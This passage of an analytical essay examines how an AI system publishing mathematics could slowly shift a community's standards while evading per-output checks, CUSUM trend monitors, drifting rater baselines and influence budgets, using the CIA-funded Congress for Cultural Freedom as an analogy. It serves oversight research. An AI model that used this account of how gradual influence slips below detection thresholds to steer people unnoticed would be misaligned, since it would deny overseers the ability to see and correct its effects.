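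Some philosophers doubt that imperceptible effects can work like this. Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that if the victim ends up in agony, some turn of the switch must have changed what he would say about his pain. If Kagan is right, perhaps one proof led a referee to ask for the checkable file. This wouldn't help the overseer much, because that proof looks like all the others and would not have had that effect if the referee had read it first.

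Parfit's puzzle is hard partly because a thousand people share the blame. The AI mathematician is more like a torturer under the old routine, who made every turn of the switch himself. Nobody would excuse him just because each turn was imperceptible. So if the total effect on mathematics were bad, it would be fairly easy to say that the AI's output had done harm. But an inspector who checked the outputs one at a time would still have nothing to report.

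### Why a more sensitive check would condemn teachers

Suppose the AI in the drift model publishes 5,000 papers a year. Over ten years, those 50,000 papers move the average standard by about 0.15, so each paper accounts for roughly three millionths of the scale. To flag a single paper, the overseer would have to set her check's threshold below that.

An ordinary supervisor in a community of 10,000 mathematicians might move one student's standard by 0.3 over several years. This would move the community's average by 0.3/10,000, or thirty millionths, ten times the effect of one of the AI's papers. Any threshold low enough to flag the paper would also flag the supervisor and every popular textbook. The numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them, because good teaching is supposed to affect students noticeably and one paper among thousands usually has very little effect.

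Counting manipulative cues more strictly would work no better, because ordinary teaching would score considerably worse than the AI's proofs. Supervisors pressure students to conform when they say that no serious journal will accept a paper in this state, and they appeal to fear when they warn that a student who skips topology will regret it.

If the overseer applied her strict threshold only to AI systems, she would flag every paper by the AI, including the illuminating ones. Her check would amount to a rule against AI publishing mathematics. Such a rule may be justified, but only by something other than the contents of the papers.

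### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

During the Cold War, the CIA spent years influencing intellectuals through essays that mostly had nothing wrong with them. Anti-communist intellectuals founded the Congress for Cultural Freedom in West Berlin in 1950. The CIA secretly funded it through a series of foundations, and a CIA agent, Michael Josselson, ran it from Paris. The Congress was meant to convince the non-communist left that communism stifled art and thought.

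According to a declassified CIA history, by 1960 the Congress had committees in 19 countries, six major journals and ten associated ones. It also sponsored conferences and concerts. Its most important magazine, the London-based *Encounter*, published Bertrand Russell, W. H. Auden, Mary McCarthy and Isaiah Berlin.

Many of the contributors didn't know who was paying, and this made them more useful. The CIA historian remarks that Americans who didn't know about the agency's role were effective because their support seemed "spontaneous and sincere". Their support probably seemed that way because it was both. A reader who searched one of their essays for lies or a hidden aim would have found neither, since the author meant what he wrote and the deception was about where the money came from.

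The arrangement lasted 16 years, although it was never completely secret. At the first meeting an East German politician called the delegates "American secret police", and the rumors continued. Diana Trilling, who sat on the board of the American branch, heard its chairman say that he would just have to phone Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, for money. Few people wanted to look into it. Walter Laqueur, who co-edited one of the Congress's journals, recalled that he didn't know and didn't "try very hard to find out". Norman Podhoretz, who sought a job as an editor of *Encounter* in 1958, had heard the rumors and thought them a romantic fantasy, but he later admitted that he might have taken the job even if he had known they were true.

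Journalists finally exposed the CIA's role by tracing its money. In April 1966 the New York Times linked the Congress and *Encounter* to the agency's secret funding. Spender, Lasky and Kristol (1966), three of the magazine's past and present editors, protested in a letter to the newspaper, *Freedom of Encounter Magazine*. They denied knowing of any "indirect" support and described the editors as "beholden to no one".

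In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* published a story about the National Student Association, another group the CIA funded. A former staff member had tipped off its reporters, who traced the association's money to what the CIA history calls "shadowy foundations and trusts with no visible means of support". Reporters elsewhere followed the same foundations and in less than a week exposed the CIA's sponsorship of dozens of organizations. In May Thomas Braden, who had run the CIA division in charge, cheerfully confirmed in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the agency had placed agents in the Congress's secretariat and in *Encounter*'s editorial offices.

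The people involved disagreed about what this meant for their independence. Stephen Spender resigned from *Encounter* and said, in a statement quoted in Prospect's *Cultural capital*, that any editor who had "knowingly or unknowingly" been involved in receiving such funds should do the same. Josselson also offered to resign, but insisted that the Congress had always been independent. Its General Assembly condemned the CIA and defended the Congress's achievements.

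The Irish writer Conor Cruise O'Brien was less forgiving in *Some Encounters with the Culturally Free*. He reported that Melvin Lasky, one of the three editors who had signed the letter, had since admitted that he knew about the money in 1963.

In 1963, before he knew anything about the CIA's involvement, O'Brien reviewed an anthology marking *Encounter*'s first ten years and concluded that the magazine's political side consistently supported American policy. Its writers were vigilant about oppression in communist countries but silent about Cuba under Batista, Guatemala and South Vietnam. No one expects an essay on Hungary to mention Guatemala, so a critic can't find a silence like this in any one essay and has to read years of issues together. Even then, O'Brien couldn't tell from the essays who was paying for the magazine, because editors who simply agreed with American policy might have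 produced much the same one.

### How much the money changed

Historians still argue about how much difference the CIA's money made. Frances Stonor Saunders, in *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999), and Joel Whitney, in *Finks* (2015), argue that the agency manipulated Cold War culture in ways that harmed the left around the world. Others doubt that it had so much power. Wilford, in *Literati dine out on the cultural cold war* (2003), calls the results mixed.

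The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Campaigning Culture and the Global Cold War*, a review of a collection of essays on the magazines, gives reasons for doubt. Josselson stopped *Encounter* from publishing something in at most five documented cases. The most notorious involved Dwight Macdonald's caustic essay on American culture, which the Congress's own Italian magazine later published. *Encounter*'s circulation peaked at around 30,000, and most of the other magazines never found much of an audience. The successful ones usually joined cultural movements that already existed. *Mundo Nuevo*, for instance, published a chapter of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* before the book came out, but it hardly created the taste for Latin American fiction. Lobster's *The Organising of Intellectual Consensus* likewise argues that the CIA promoted views that people on the left already held.

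The CIA's own historians rate the Congress for Cultural Freedom more highly. In the declassified history *Origins of the Congress of Cultural Freedom, 1949-50 Cultural Cold War*, Warner (1995) writes that the Congress was reputed to be one of the agency's "more daring and effective" covert operations. Warner credits it with helping to discredit communism among intellectuals, and notes that by 1967 few serious observers thought the Soviet Union had advanced culture. But the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 had probably done more to persuade them than any magazine.

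The skeptics seem right about most of the magazines, but their evidence that Josselson seldom interfered is less convincing. A sponsor who chooses editors with the right opinions has little need to interfere, as O'Brien pointed out about *Encounter* in 1967. Funding views that people already hold can also change which views seem normal.

### Looking for intent instead

The history of the Congress for Cultural Freedom suggests that an overseer should investigate the producer instead of its products. People who set out to change a community's standards often write down what they are doing. No essay in *Encounter* stated the CIA's purpose, but an internal document for 1955 described the aim of winning intellectuals as "a strategic asset" against the Soviet Union. Investigators of an AI system could examine its training objective, any plans it writes while it works, and its developer's internal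 messages and funding.

They also need a way to recognize intent in a machine. Franklin and colleagues recommend a behavioral test, under which an AI aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognize the outcome when it happens, predicts that its action will lead to it, and stands to gain from it. They also recommend looking for an incentive, which exists if a behavior increases the system's reward in training.

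These tests can distinguish producers whose papers look alike. For example, one developer might reward its AI whenever a proof checker accepts a proof, while another rewards its AI for citations over the following five years. Both AIs might publish terse, correct proofs, but only the second would earn more reward in training if its readers came to like terse proofs. The training records would show this difference, though the papers would not.

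Such records can take a long time to obtain. The CIA kept its role officially secret for 16 years, though many in the literary world gossiped about it, and much of the exposure began with an insider's tip. A private company can keep its training data and internal messages confidential without setting up front foundations.

Records of intent don't help detect influence that is a by-product, because nobody intended it. An investigator might read everything the first developer wrote and find only a sincere wish for correct proofs. She could rightly conclude that the company hadn't plotted to change mathematicians' taste, but its AI may still have changed it.

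A developer may not plan for its AI to change what referees ask for, but may notice the change and carry on because it is good for business. Under the European guidelines, a manipulative system can break the law even if no one intended harm, unless the harm is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent or reduce it. The AI mathematician would still not be banned, since it uses no forbidden technique. But an internal memo about referees starting to ask for the company's format would at least show when the company knew.

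## Why slow change passes thresholds and trend monitors

An overseer who finds nothing wrong with any single paper, and no revealing memo, can still use a trend monitor, such as a yearly survey of mathematicians. Factories have used trend monitors since the 1920s to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Statisticians can calculate how long a monitor will take to detect a change of a given size, and for small changes it can take a very long time.

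### Adding up small deviations

The simplest monitor, the Shewhart chart, compares the latest measurement with a threshold. It catches large jumps well. But it ignores earlier measurements (Xie, Zou and colleagues, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, 2021), so a hundred slightly high readings in a row count for no more than one.

The CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum", deals with this by keeping a running total. Suppose the overseer wants to catch an upward shift of δ standard deviations. Each period she works out z, the number of standard deviations by which the new measurement exceeds the old average, and adds δz − δ²/2 to her total. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero. While nothing has changed, z averages zero, so the total tends to fall by δ²/2 per period and stays near the bottom. After the shift, z averages δ, and the total tends to rise by δ²/2 per period.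 She raises the alarm when it reaches ln(A), a threshold that guarantees an average of at least A periods between false alarms. Climbing that far in steps of δ²/2 takes roughly this many periods:

delay ≈ 2·ln(A)/δ²

If an analyst accepts one false alarm in 1,000 periods, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 14 periods to detect. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 221 periods, or 221 years if she measures once a year.

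According to *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022), no test with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay than hers, provided she knows in advance what size of shift to look for. The threshold of ln(A) is cautious, and she could tune it to detect small shifts sooner, but they would still take many times longer to detect than large ones.

She could also accept more false alarms in exchange for faster detection. Xie and colleagues simulate a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the data. With a low threshold of 2, the test catches the shift 60 observations after it begins. A threshold of 1 would catch it sooner, but would also trigger a false alarm at observation 112, nearly 400 observations before the shift. If a monitor of mathematicians' taste often raised false alarms, people would soon ignore it.

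### Fixed and rolling baselines

The formula describes a single shift of constant size. A drift keeps growing, which makes it easier to catch, as long as the overseer keeps comparing new measurements with the original state.

In the drift model where the AI supplies half the canon, the average standard rises by 0.016 in the first year. Suppose the overseer asks 100 mathematicians each year to place their own standard on the scale, and their answers have a standard deviation of 0.2. Each year's average has a standard error of 0.2/√100, or 0.02, so the difference between two years' averages has a standard error of about 0.028. The first year's rise is only about 0.6 standard errors, too little to distinguish from chance. Over ten years, the average rises by about 0.15, or about five standard errors, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

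| Year | True average standard | Change since the previous year, in standard errors | Change since year zero, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.4 | 9.4 |
| 34 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 14.1 |

An overseer who uses a rolling baseline, comparing each year with the one before, has weaker evidence as the drift goes on. With a threshold of three standard errors, she has less than a 1% chance of an alarm in any given year. An overseer with a fixed baseline does far better. If earlier surveys have measured the original average precisely, a CUSUM test set to detect a shift of one standard error would typically raise an alarm in about the fifth year.

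More data would also help. With 2,500 mathematicians in each survey, the first year's rise would be almost three standard errors. But the overseer would then find real changes nearly every year, even in healthy communities, and would have to decide how large a change deserves attention. If she sets the threshold at 0.02 a year, the drift will stay below it every year.

Part of the noise comes from people who don't answer consistently. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included the same six cases twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, answers to the same case changed 6–20% of the time on average. People wavered most on cases with many considerations on both sides, and whether a paper explains enough is probably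 that kind of question. A large sample mostly cancels out these errors, but it doesn't cancel out a passing fashion that affects everyone in the same year. Even a big survey would therefore show some years that look like the start of a trend.

Fixed baselines detect slow drift much better than rolling ones, but they also flag healthy change. Against a baseline from 1900, every branch of mathematics would set off the alarm. A rolling baseline avoids these false alarms, but it also misses the slow drift the overseer needs to detect. Another drawback of a fixed baseline is that it requires measurements from before the drift began. Go had game records, but hardly anyone has surveyed mathematicians about how much explanation they expect from a proof.

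### When the raters drift too

All these calculations assume that mathematicians use the rating scale the same way every year. Suppose they rate how much explanation a good paper should contain, from "very little" to "a great deal". People judge what counts as a great deal by the papers they have read. A student who learned from the AI's proofs might sincerely answer "a great deal" and mean two sentences of explanation before the main lemma.

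If the meaning of the words shifts by four fifths as much as the standards do, the survey will record only the remaining fifth of the change. After ten years, the measured change would be one standard error instead of five. After 34 years, when the community has moved halfway to the AI's standard, it would be 2.8 standard errors instead of 14, which is below a threshold of three. A bigger survey would help detect the remaining fraction, but if the meaning shifted as much as the standards did, a survey of any size would have no change to measure.

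The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a similar problem in his own profession in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measures later losses against them. Stocks have shrunk by the time the next generation starts, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as normal. The profession can therefore lose track of how many fish there used to be even if no scientist makes an arithmetical mistake.

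Pauly offered an argument and some anecdotes, but researchers have since collected much more data. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages see the state of their environment. Of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction, 55 showed older people holding higher baselines, meaning they remembered better conditions or perceived more decline. In one Italian case, the youngest fishers named over 80% fewer depleted species than the oldest.

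The count is not decisive, because Soga and Gaston tallied the direction of each result without regard to its size or statistical significance. They also suspect that fisheries researchers who found no effect of age often didn't publish. Old people may remember the past as better than it was, and professors have long complained about their students' writing. But fish stocks have fallen in many of these places, so nostalgia is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

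Baselines can also move much faster than one generation replaces another. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted weather tweets by county and week, and compared places by how far their recent temperatures had departed from those of 1981–1990. People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusual, but unusual cold no longer drew extra comment in places that had had the same cold for more than five years. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

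Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to climate projections under high emissions. The country becomes drastically hotter over the century relative to the 1981–2010 average, but with the moving baseline, the average year seems only slightly warmer than normal and about 26% of years seem cooler.

The same arithmetic applies to the mathematicians, whose standard has moved by 0.4 after 34 years of drift. If they compared it with its average from two to eight years earlier, they would notice a change of about 0.04.

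Tweets are an imperfect guide to what people believe. Someone may stop posting about warm winters because they are no longer news, even though she remembers skating on the lake. But Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made people gloomier after five to ten years of exposure, so people had stopped remarking on the weather without getting used to it.

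An overseer of mathematics would want a second measure that doesn't depend on what people now consider normal. She could give students a published proof and test whether they can adapt it to a slightly different problem. If their scores fell over the years while referees kept rating new papers as clear, she would have reason to suspect that the referees' standards had shifted. But she would have to think of the test early, while people still cared about what it measures.

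### Blue dots and explanatory proofs

The overseer could have mathematicians sort papers instead of asking them about their standards. Each year she would give a panel of referees a sample of new papers and ask them to pick out the explanatory ones. If they pick out fewer each year, explanation is in decline.

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the panel would understate the decline. In the first of its seven studies, 21 Harvard students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and at first half of them came from the blue end. After the first 200 dots, that share fell in steps to 6% for some of the students, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The students for whom the share stayed at half didn't change their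 judgments.

Levari and colleagues tried to prevent the effect by telling people in advance that blue dots would become rarer, instructing them to be consistent, and offering $10 to the five most consistent. None of these measures stopped people's idea of blue from widening. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed.

The effect extended beyond colors to ethical judgments. In the last study, people played members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected ambiguous ones they would have let through at the start.

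A panel of referees with the same habit would count more middling papers as explanatory as the clearly explanatory ones disappeared. If the overseer also asked them to pick out terse papers, they would apply that label more strictly as terse papers became common. Both errors would make the drift look smaller than it is.

One of the studies weakens the claim that slow change is especially hard to see. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 6% all at once, participants' idea of blue widened just as much as when the drop was gradual. So raters may drift after a fast change too. A slow change gets past the monitor mainly because each year's difference is small.

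People don't always widen a category as examples of it become rare. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot experiment with 51 people and found the usual widening when participants got no feedback. When a computer corrected them after every dot, using a fixed definition of blue, the effect reversed, and they counted fewer shades as blue as the blue dots became rare. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had the corrected round first didn't widen their category after the corrections stopped. The effect of training against a fixed definition can apparently last for a while. But somebody has to supply the definition, and a panel that received such corrections might exaggerate a decline in what it was judging.

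In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor review later work in which the effect appeared in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that it depends on what people already believe about a category. They also trained a small neural network to sort items into two categories and then made one category rare. The network erred in the opposite direction from Levari's students, recognizing only 61% of the rare items, although it had performed well when the categories were balanced. An overseer who replaced her referees with a program to keep the standard fixed could therefore still get a count that changes with the mix of papers. She could at least rerun the program on old papers to measure its error.

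None of these experiments tested experts who judged work in their own field over years and could argue with colleagues about it. Referees might keep their standards more stable than students judging the color of dots did. They might also keep them less stable, because the depth of a proof can't be measured the way a dot's color can.

### Limiting how far an AI may move people

One could limit a change in advance instead of trying to catch it afterward. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest that AI systems should obey a constraint called bounded influence, which limits how much and how quickly a system may shift people's preferences. They say that preference change is natural, and they worry about large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system.

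A speed limit alone would not stop the AI mathematician from shifting the community's standards. Suppose its developer forbids it to move the community's average by more than 0.02 in any year. No yearly shift in the drift model exceeds 0.016, so the AI would comply every year while the average moved from 0.2 to 0.6 and on toward 1. Under a stricter limit of 0.005, the move from 0.2 to 0.6 would take at least 80 years, but the average would still approach 1.

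Kanwal and Tran's first rule limits how far people's preferences can move from a baseline, which is stronger than the limit on speed they describe. At every moment, it caps the gap between people's expected preferences under the AI and what those preferences would have been under the baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for education, a human tutor. In the drift model, the standard would stay at 0.2 without the AI, so a cap of 0.02 would allow the AI's first year and rule out its second, by which time the gap is 0.03.

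Their second rule limits the total gap, added up over every step. After ten years of drift, the total is about 0.83. If the AI then stops publishing and the community stays where it is, the gap remains, so the total keeps growing by about 0.15 a year. If the limit is 1, the AI will exceed it in the twelfth year, two years after its last paper.

That may be fair for a bad change, since the harm continues too, but the sum grows in the same way when the change is good. Suppose the AI's example persuades mathematicians to stop citing unwritten lemmas, and this improvement counts as a shift of 0.05. It would use up the budget in 20 years. After that, the AI could stop adding to the sum only by getting people to cite unwritten lemmas again. Under the rule, an AI that planned ahead would do better not to encourage the improvement at all.

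Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They leave open the size of the budget, the period it covers and the choice of baseline. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases where existing preferences are harmful, such as addiction or discrimination. A short period would keep good changes from exhausting the budget. But if the developer resets both the baseline and the budget each period, the rule becomes a rolling comparison, and slow drift passes it again. The developer would also have to solve the attribution problem to measure the gap at all.

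The total would probably work better as a trigger for a review than as grounds for a ban. A large total shows the developer that people have spent a long time far from where they would otherwise have been. The formula doesn't measure whether they are better off, so somebody should then ask.

### Does slowness give people time to correct?

Slow change does give people more time to notice it and turn back, which is a large advantage over fast change. If an AI transformed mathematics in two years, a generation of students would be halfway through their degrees before any committee had met, whereas a drift over 30 years would leave time for dozens of meetings.

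The drift model partly supports this reply. Suppose the overseer has a fixed baseline, raters who don't drift, and a threshold of three standard errors. The comparison with year zero passes the threshold in the sixth year if the AI supplies half the canon, but takes 28 years if it supplies a tenth. In both cases the community's standard has moved by less than 0.1 by then, so the slower drift has done no more damage than the faster drift.

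The later a shift is detected, the fewer members of the original community are left to correct it. About 78% are still working after six years, but only about 32% after 28. If the raters' standards drift along with everyone else's, the shift is detected even later or not at all.

So the reply holds under certain conditions. One is that the old standard is still on record in a form people can compare with their present judgments. Old papers aren't enough, because a reader with new taste will find them long-winded. The overseer needs to know what people thought of them at the time. She could, for example, have a panel grade 50 proofs in year zero and give reasons, then ask new panels to grade the same proofs every few years, much as Keswani and colleagues repeated their kidney cases. The proofs don't change, so if the grades fall steadily, the raters' standards must have changed.

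Somebody must also be able to apply the old standard to new work, as the computer did when it identified the blue dots for Lyu's participants. Long-serving mathematicians are the natural candidates, but they may have lost the old taste. *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* notes that a person's baseline can shift within her own lifetime. It might be safer to keep a few departments or journals working in the old way, so that their members use the standard instead of trying to remember it.

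Finally, there has to be a practical way to reverse the change. In the drift model, the standard doesn't return on its own when the AI stops publishing, because newcomers then learn from a community whose standard has already shifted. To reverse the shift, someone would have to fill half the canon with explanatory work, and closing half the gap would then take about 34 years, as long as the original shift took.

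Doctors turned away from liberal opioid prescribing only after overdose deaths provided a measure that didn't depend on medical opinion. By then, many of their patients were already addicted. Mathematicians would have less at stake and might change course as quickly as Go professionals did, but they would still need people who could teach them to write the old kind of proof.

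## Why diffuse influence is hard to trace to a source

Suppose the overseer started her surveys early, and they show that mathematicians value explanation less than they did ten years ago. She still can't tell from them whether the AI mathematician is responsible. Mathematicians change their minds for many reasons, and some wanted checkable proofs before the AI had published anything.

If the AI influenced mathematicians, their standards differ from what they would have been without it. In the drift model, the average standard stays at 0.2 without the AI and rises to about 0.35 in ten years if the AI supplies half the canon. The 0.2 baseline is an assumption, and real mathematicians might have reached 0.3 anyway because proof checkers were getting easier to use, which would make the AI's influence only 0.05. Or they might have tired of proof checkers and drifted down to 0.1, which would make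 its influence 0.25. Surveys would show the same rise to 0.35 in each case. The AI could even have a large influence with no visible change, if its proofs kept the average at 0.2 when it would otherwise have fallen.

### The history nobody observes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this idea into mathematical form. They write θ for a person's "cognitive state", which covers whatever affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Over H steps of time she passes through a sequence of states, θ₀, θ₁ and so on up to θ_{H−1}. Chance plays a part, so each way the AI might behave, called a policy and written π, gives a probability distribution over these sequences. Carroll and colleagues compare it with the distribution under π_noop, a policy of always doing nothing. The AI influences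 the person if the two distributions differ:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

For example, a mathematician might have a 30% chance of coming to prefer terse proofs within ten years without the AI, and a 50% chance with it. By this definition, the AI influences her. Among 100 mathematicians like her, about 50 would change with the AI and about 30 without it, but nobody could pick out the extra 20. Carroll and colleagues define influence for one person and suggest that the same model could describe a group's combined preferences.

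The overseer can observe only the history in which the AI published. Medical researchers have the same problem with each patient, so they give a drug to some patients and not to others. There is only one mathematical community, so she can't do this with mathematics as a whole.

"Doing nothing" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the developer never built the AI, or that it built the AI but kept its proofs private. In either case, a rival company might have filled the canon with proofs in the same terse style. If so, removing the first AI would change nothing, so by the definition it had no influence. If the first AI would likewise have replaced the rival's, the rival's AI had no influence either, although mathematicians would still be writing long proofs if neither existed. The overseer would do better to treat the two as a set, as Parfit did with his torturers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge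 that inaction is hard to specify in practice, and they advise more caution about influence in settings where this is especially hard.

### Copying and resemblance

Since the overseer can't compare two histories, she might compare people. She might find that mathematicians whose collaborators write tersely tend to start writing tersely themselves. This could be because the taste spreads from person to person, because people choose collaborators who resemble them, or both.

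*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) introduces the problem with a question parents ask their children: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Suppose Ian jumps after his friend Joey. Joey may have inspired him, the two may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under them both. Stopping Joey would also stop Ian only in the first case.

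Suppose half of all mathematicians have always liked computers, nobody has recorded which ones, and everyone collaborates with someone of the same type. Those who like computers have an 80% chance of taking up the terse style, the others have a 20% chance, and nobody copies anybody. If a mathematician's collaborator has taken up the style, there is an 80% chance that both of them like computers, so her own chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If her collaborator hasn't, her chance is 32%. An investigator would see that people with terse collaborators are more than twice as likely to write tersely, and could easily conclude that collaborators pick up the style from each other.

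Shalizi and Thomas proved that this is a general problem. When an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and what they do, researchers can't tell from records of friendships and behavior whether friends copied each other or were already alike, unless they make strong extra assumptions. Recording more traits helps, but researchers may always have missed some. Aral and colleagues, for instance, matched users of an instant messaging service on 46 characteristics, and Shalizi and Thomas point out that unmeasured similarities could still account for part of the apparent contagion.

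One test for influence uses one-way friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, then Joey should influence Ian more than Ian influences Joey, whereas a similarity between them should presumably look the same in both directions. Christakis and Fowler used this argument to support their claim that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks in which nobody influenced anybody, and the same asymmetry appeared in about 77% of them.

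Investigators can just as easily make the opposite mistake and attribute the effects of copying to a difference between groups. In another simulation, people belonged to two social types, made friends mostly within their own type and copied their friends' choices at random. Neither type preferred either choice, but each choice became associated with a type, and later in the same run the association reversed. Someone investigating mathematics could similarly find that algebraists write tersely and geometers don't, and conclude that terse writing suits algebra, when the algebraists might have copied one another, starting with a few who read the AI's papers.

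Influence could still be measured if the overseer could decide by lottery who reads the AI's proofs, because readers and non-readers would then resemble each other on average in every trait, recorded or not. But mathematicians choose their own reading, so the two groups may already differ in ways that nobody recorded.

### When the influence reaches everyone

Even a lottery works only if the people who don't read the AI's papers are unaffected by them. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, expect AI's effects to reach people who never use it. In their example, one family member becomes very sure of political claims after talking to a chatbot, and the rest of the household starts to accept weaker evidence. This is a conjecture they don't measure, but it matches how people in the drift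 model learn from one another.

Suppose half of mathematicians read the AI's papers, and the others only talk to colleagues who do. Everyone starts at 0.2. Ten years later the readers are at 0.4 and the non-readers at 0.3. If nobody would have moved without the AI, it has shifted the readers by 0.2 and the non-readers by 0.1. But an investigator who compares the two groups will report an effect of 0.1, half the true effect on readers. If the non-readers later catch up completely, the AI's influence will be at its greatest, but she will find no difference between the groups and may report that it has no influence.

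People also forget where they got a habit. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, call this "provenance laundering". Once someone adopts a machine's phrasing, listeners take it as her own, and she may do so herself. A referee who asks for the checkable file would probably credit her old supervisor for the habit. She might be right, but the supervisor could have picked it up from the AI's papers.

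### Several causes at once

Colleagues also share surroundings, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a separate problem from resemblance. Two mathematicians in one department may both start writing tersely because their dean now counts papers, even if they have nothing else in common and never read each other's work.

The AI's share of the canon would probably grow during the same years in which proof checkers improve, journals change their rules and rival AI systems appear. If all these changes happen together, the overseer can't tell from the yearly figures which of them changed the standard. To find out, she would need a place where one of them happened and the others didn't.

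Even with perfect knowledge, the overseer might not be able to divide the responsibility. Suppose the AI's proofs have no effect on taste unless journals require checkable files, and the journals' rule has no effect unless the AI supplies examples to imitate. Together they move the standard by 0.15. Removing either one would undo the whole shift, so each has an effect of 0.15, and the two effects add up to twice the actual change. The overseer could give each half the credit, but this would be a bookkeeping convention rather than a discovery about mathematicians.

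### Measuring a firm's power to steer

Some researchers measure what a company could do to people instead of what it has done. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, had digital platforms such as video services in mind. Let U be the set of people who use the platform and F the set of changes the firm could make, such as different ways of ranking videos. For each person u, z(u) describes her current behavior, and z_f(u) describes what it would be if the firm made the change f. The firm's performative power is

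P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

For each possible change, one calculates the expected distance each person would move and averages it over everyone, then picks the change with the largest average. Movements in opposite directions don't cancel, because only their size counts. If a new ranking makes one viewer watch two more hours and another two fewer, and doesn't affect a third, the average movement is 4/3 hours, even though total viewing is unchanged.

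To estimate performative power, an investigator needs evidence about z_f(u), what people would do after a change, but doesn't need to know the firm's goals or market share. She can get this evidence by making the change for randomly chosen users, or by exploiting sharp breaks in how a platform displays content. The measured effect of any single change is a minimum estimate of the firm's power, since another available change might have a larger effect. In *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured the power of search engines with a browser extension that randomly rearranged volunteers' search results, so they didn't need the companies to run the experiment.

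In Hardt and colleagues' theoretical model, monopolies have the most performative power, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce it to zero. This would give the overseer only limited reassurance, because customers in the model can escape one firm's demands by going to the other, whereas mathematicians can't escape a terse style by switching between two AI systems that both write tersely.

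A second difficulty is that taste moves slowly. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* applies the measure to people's values, and a commenter on it objects that the measure covers only one step ahead. In the drift model, measuring the AI's power over a single year would give about 0.016, because only that year's newcomers have moved, yet the same AI could eventually shift the average by 0.8. The commenter prefers to ask what a person's values would have been without the AI's actions, which is the comparison Carroll and colleagues make.

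### Tracing AI-favored words

Researchers have nevertheless traced one diffuse influence of AI well by counting words. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, used certain words unusually often, most famously "delve". Scientists who used it to polish their abstracts published those words, perhaps without noticing them.

Epidemiologists estimated the death toll of COVID-19 by comparing deaths during the pandemic with the number expected from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) applies this method to the words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It extends each word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict how often the word would appear in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as predicted. The word "potential" was already common, and the share of abstracts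 containing it exceeded the prediction by 5.2 percentage points.

The pandemic had also changed scientists' vocabulary, but the words it added were names of things, such as "remdesivir". The words that became unusually common in 2024 were almost all style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. Kobak and colleagues analyzed many of these words together and concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

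This is a minimum, since AI can edit an abstract without adding a telltale word. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get closer to the true figure. Let p be the share of purely human texts that would contain a given word and q the share of all texts that do. If AI had a hand in a share β of the texts, then even if every one of those contained the word, it would still be missing from a share (1 − p)(1 − β) of all texts. So 1 − q is at least (1 − p)(1 − β), and rearranging gives

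β ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p)

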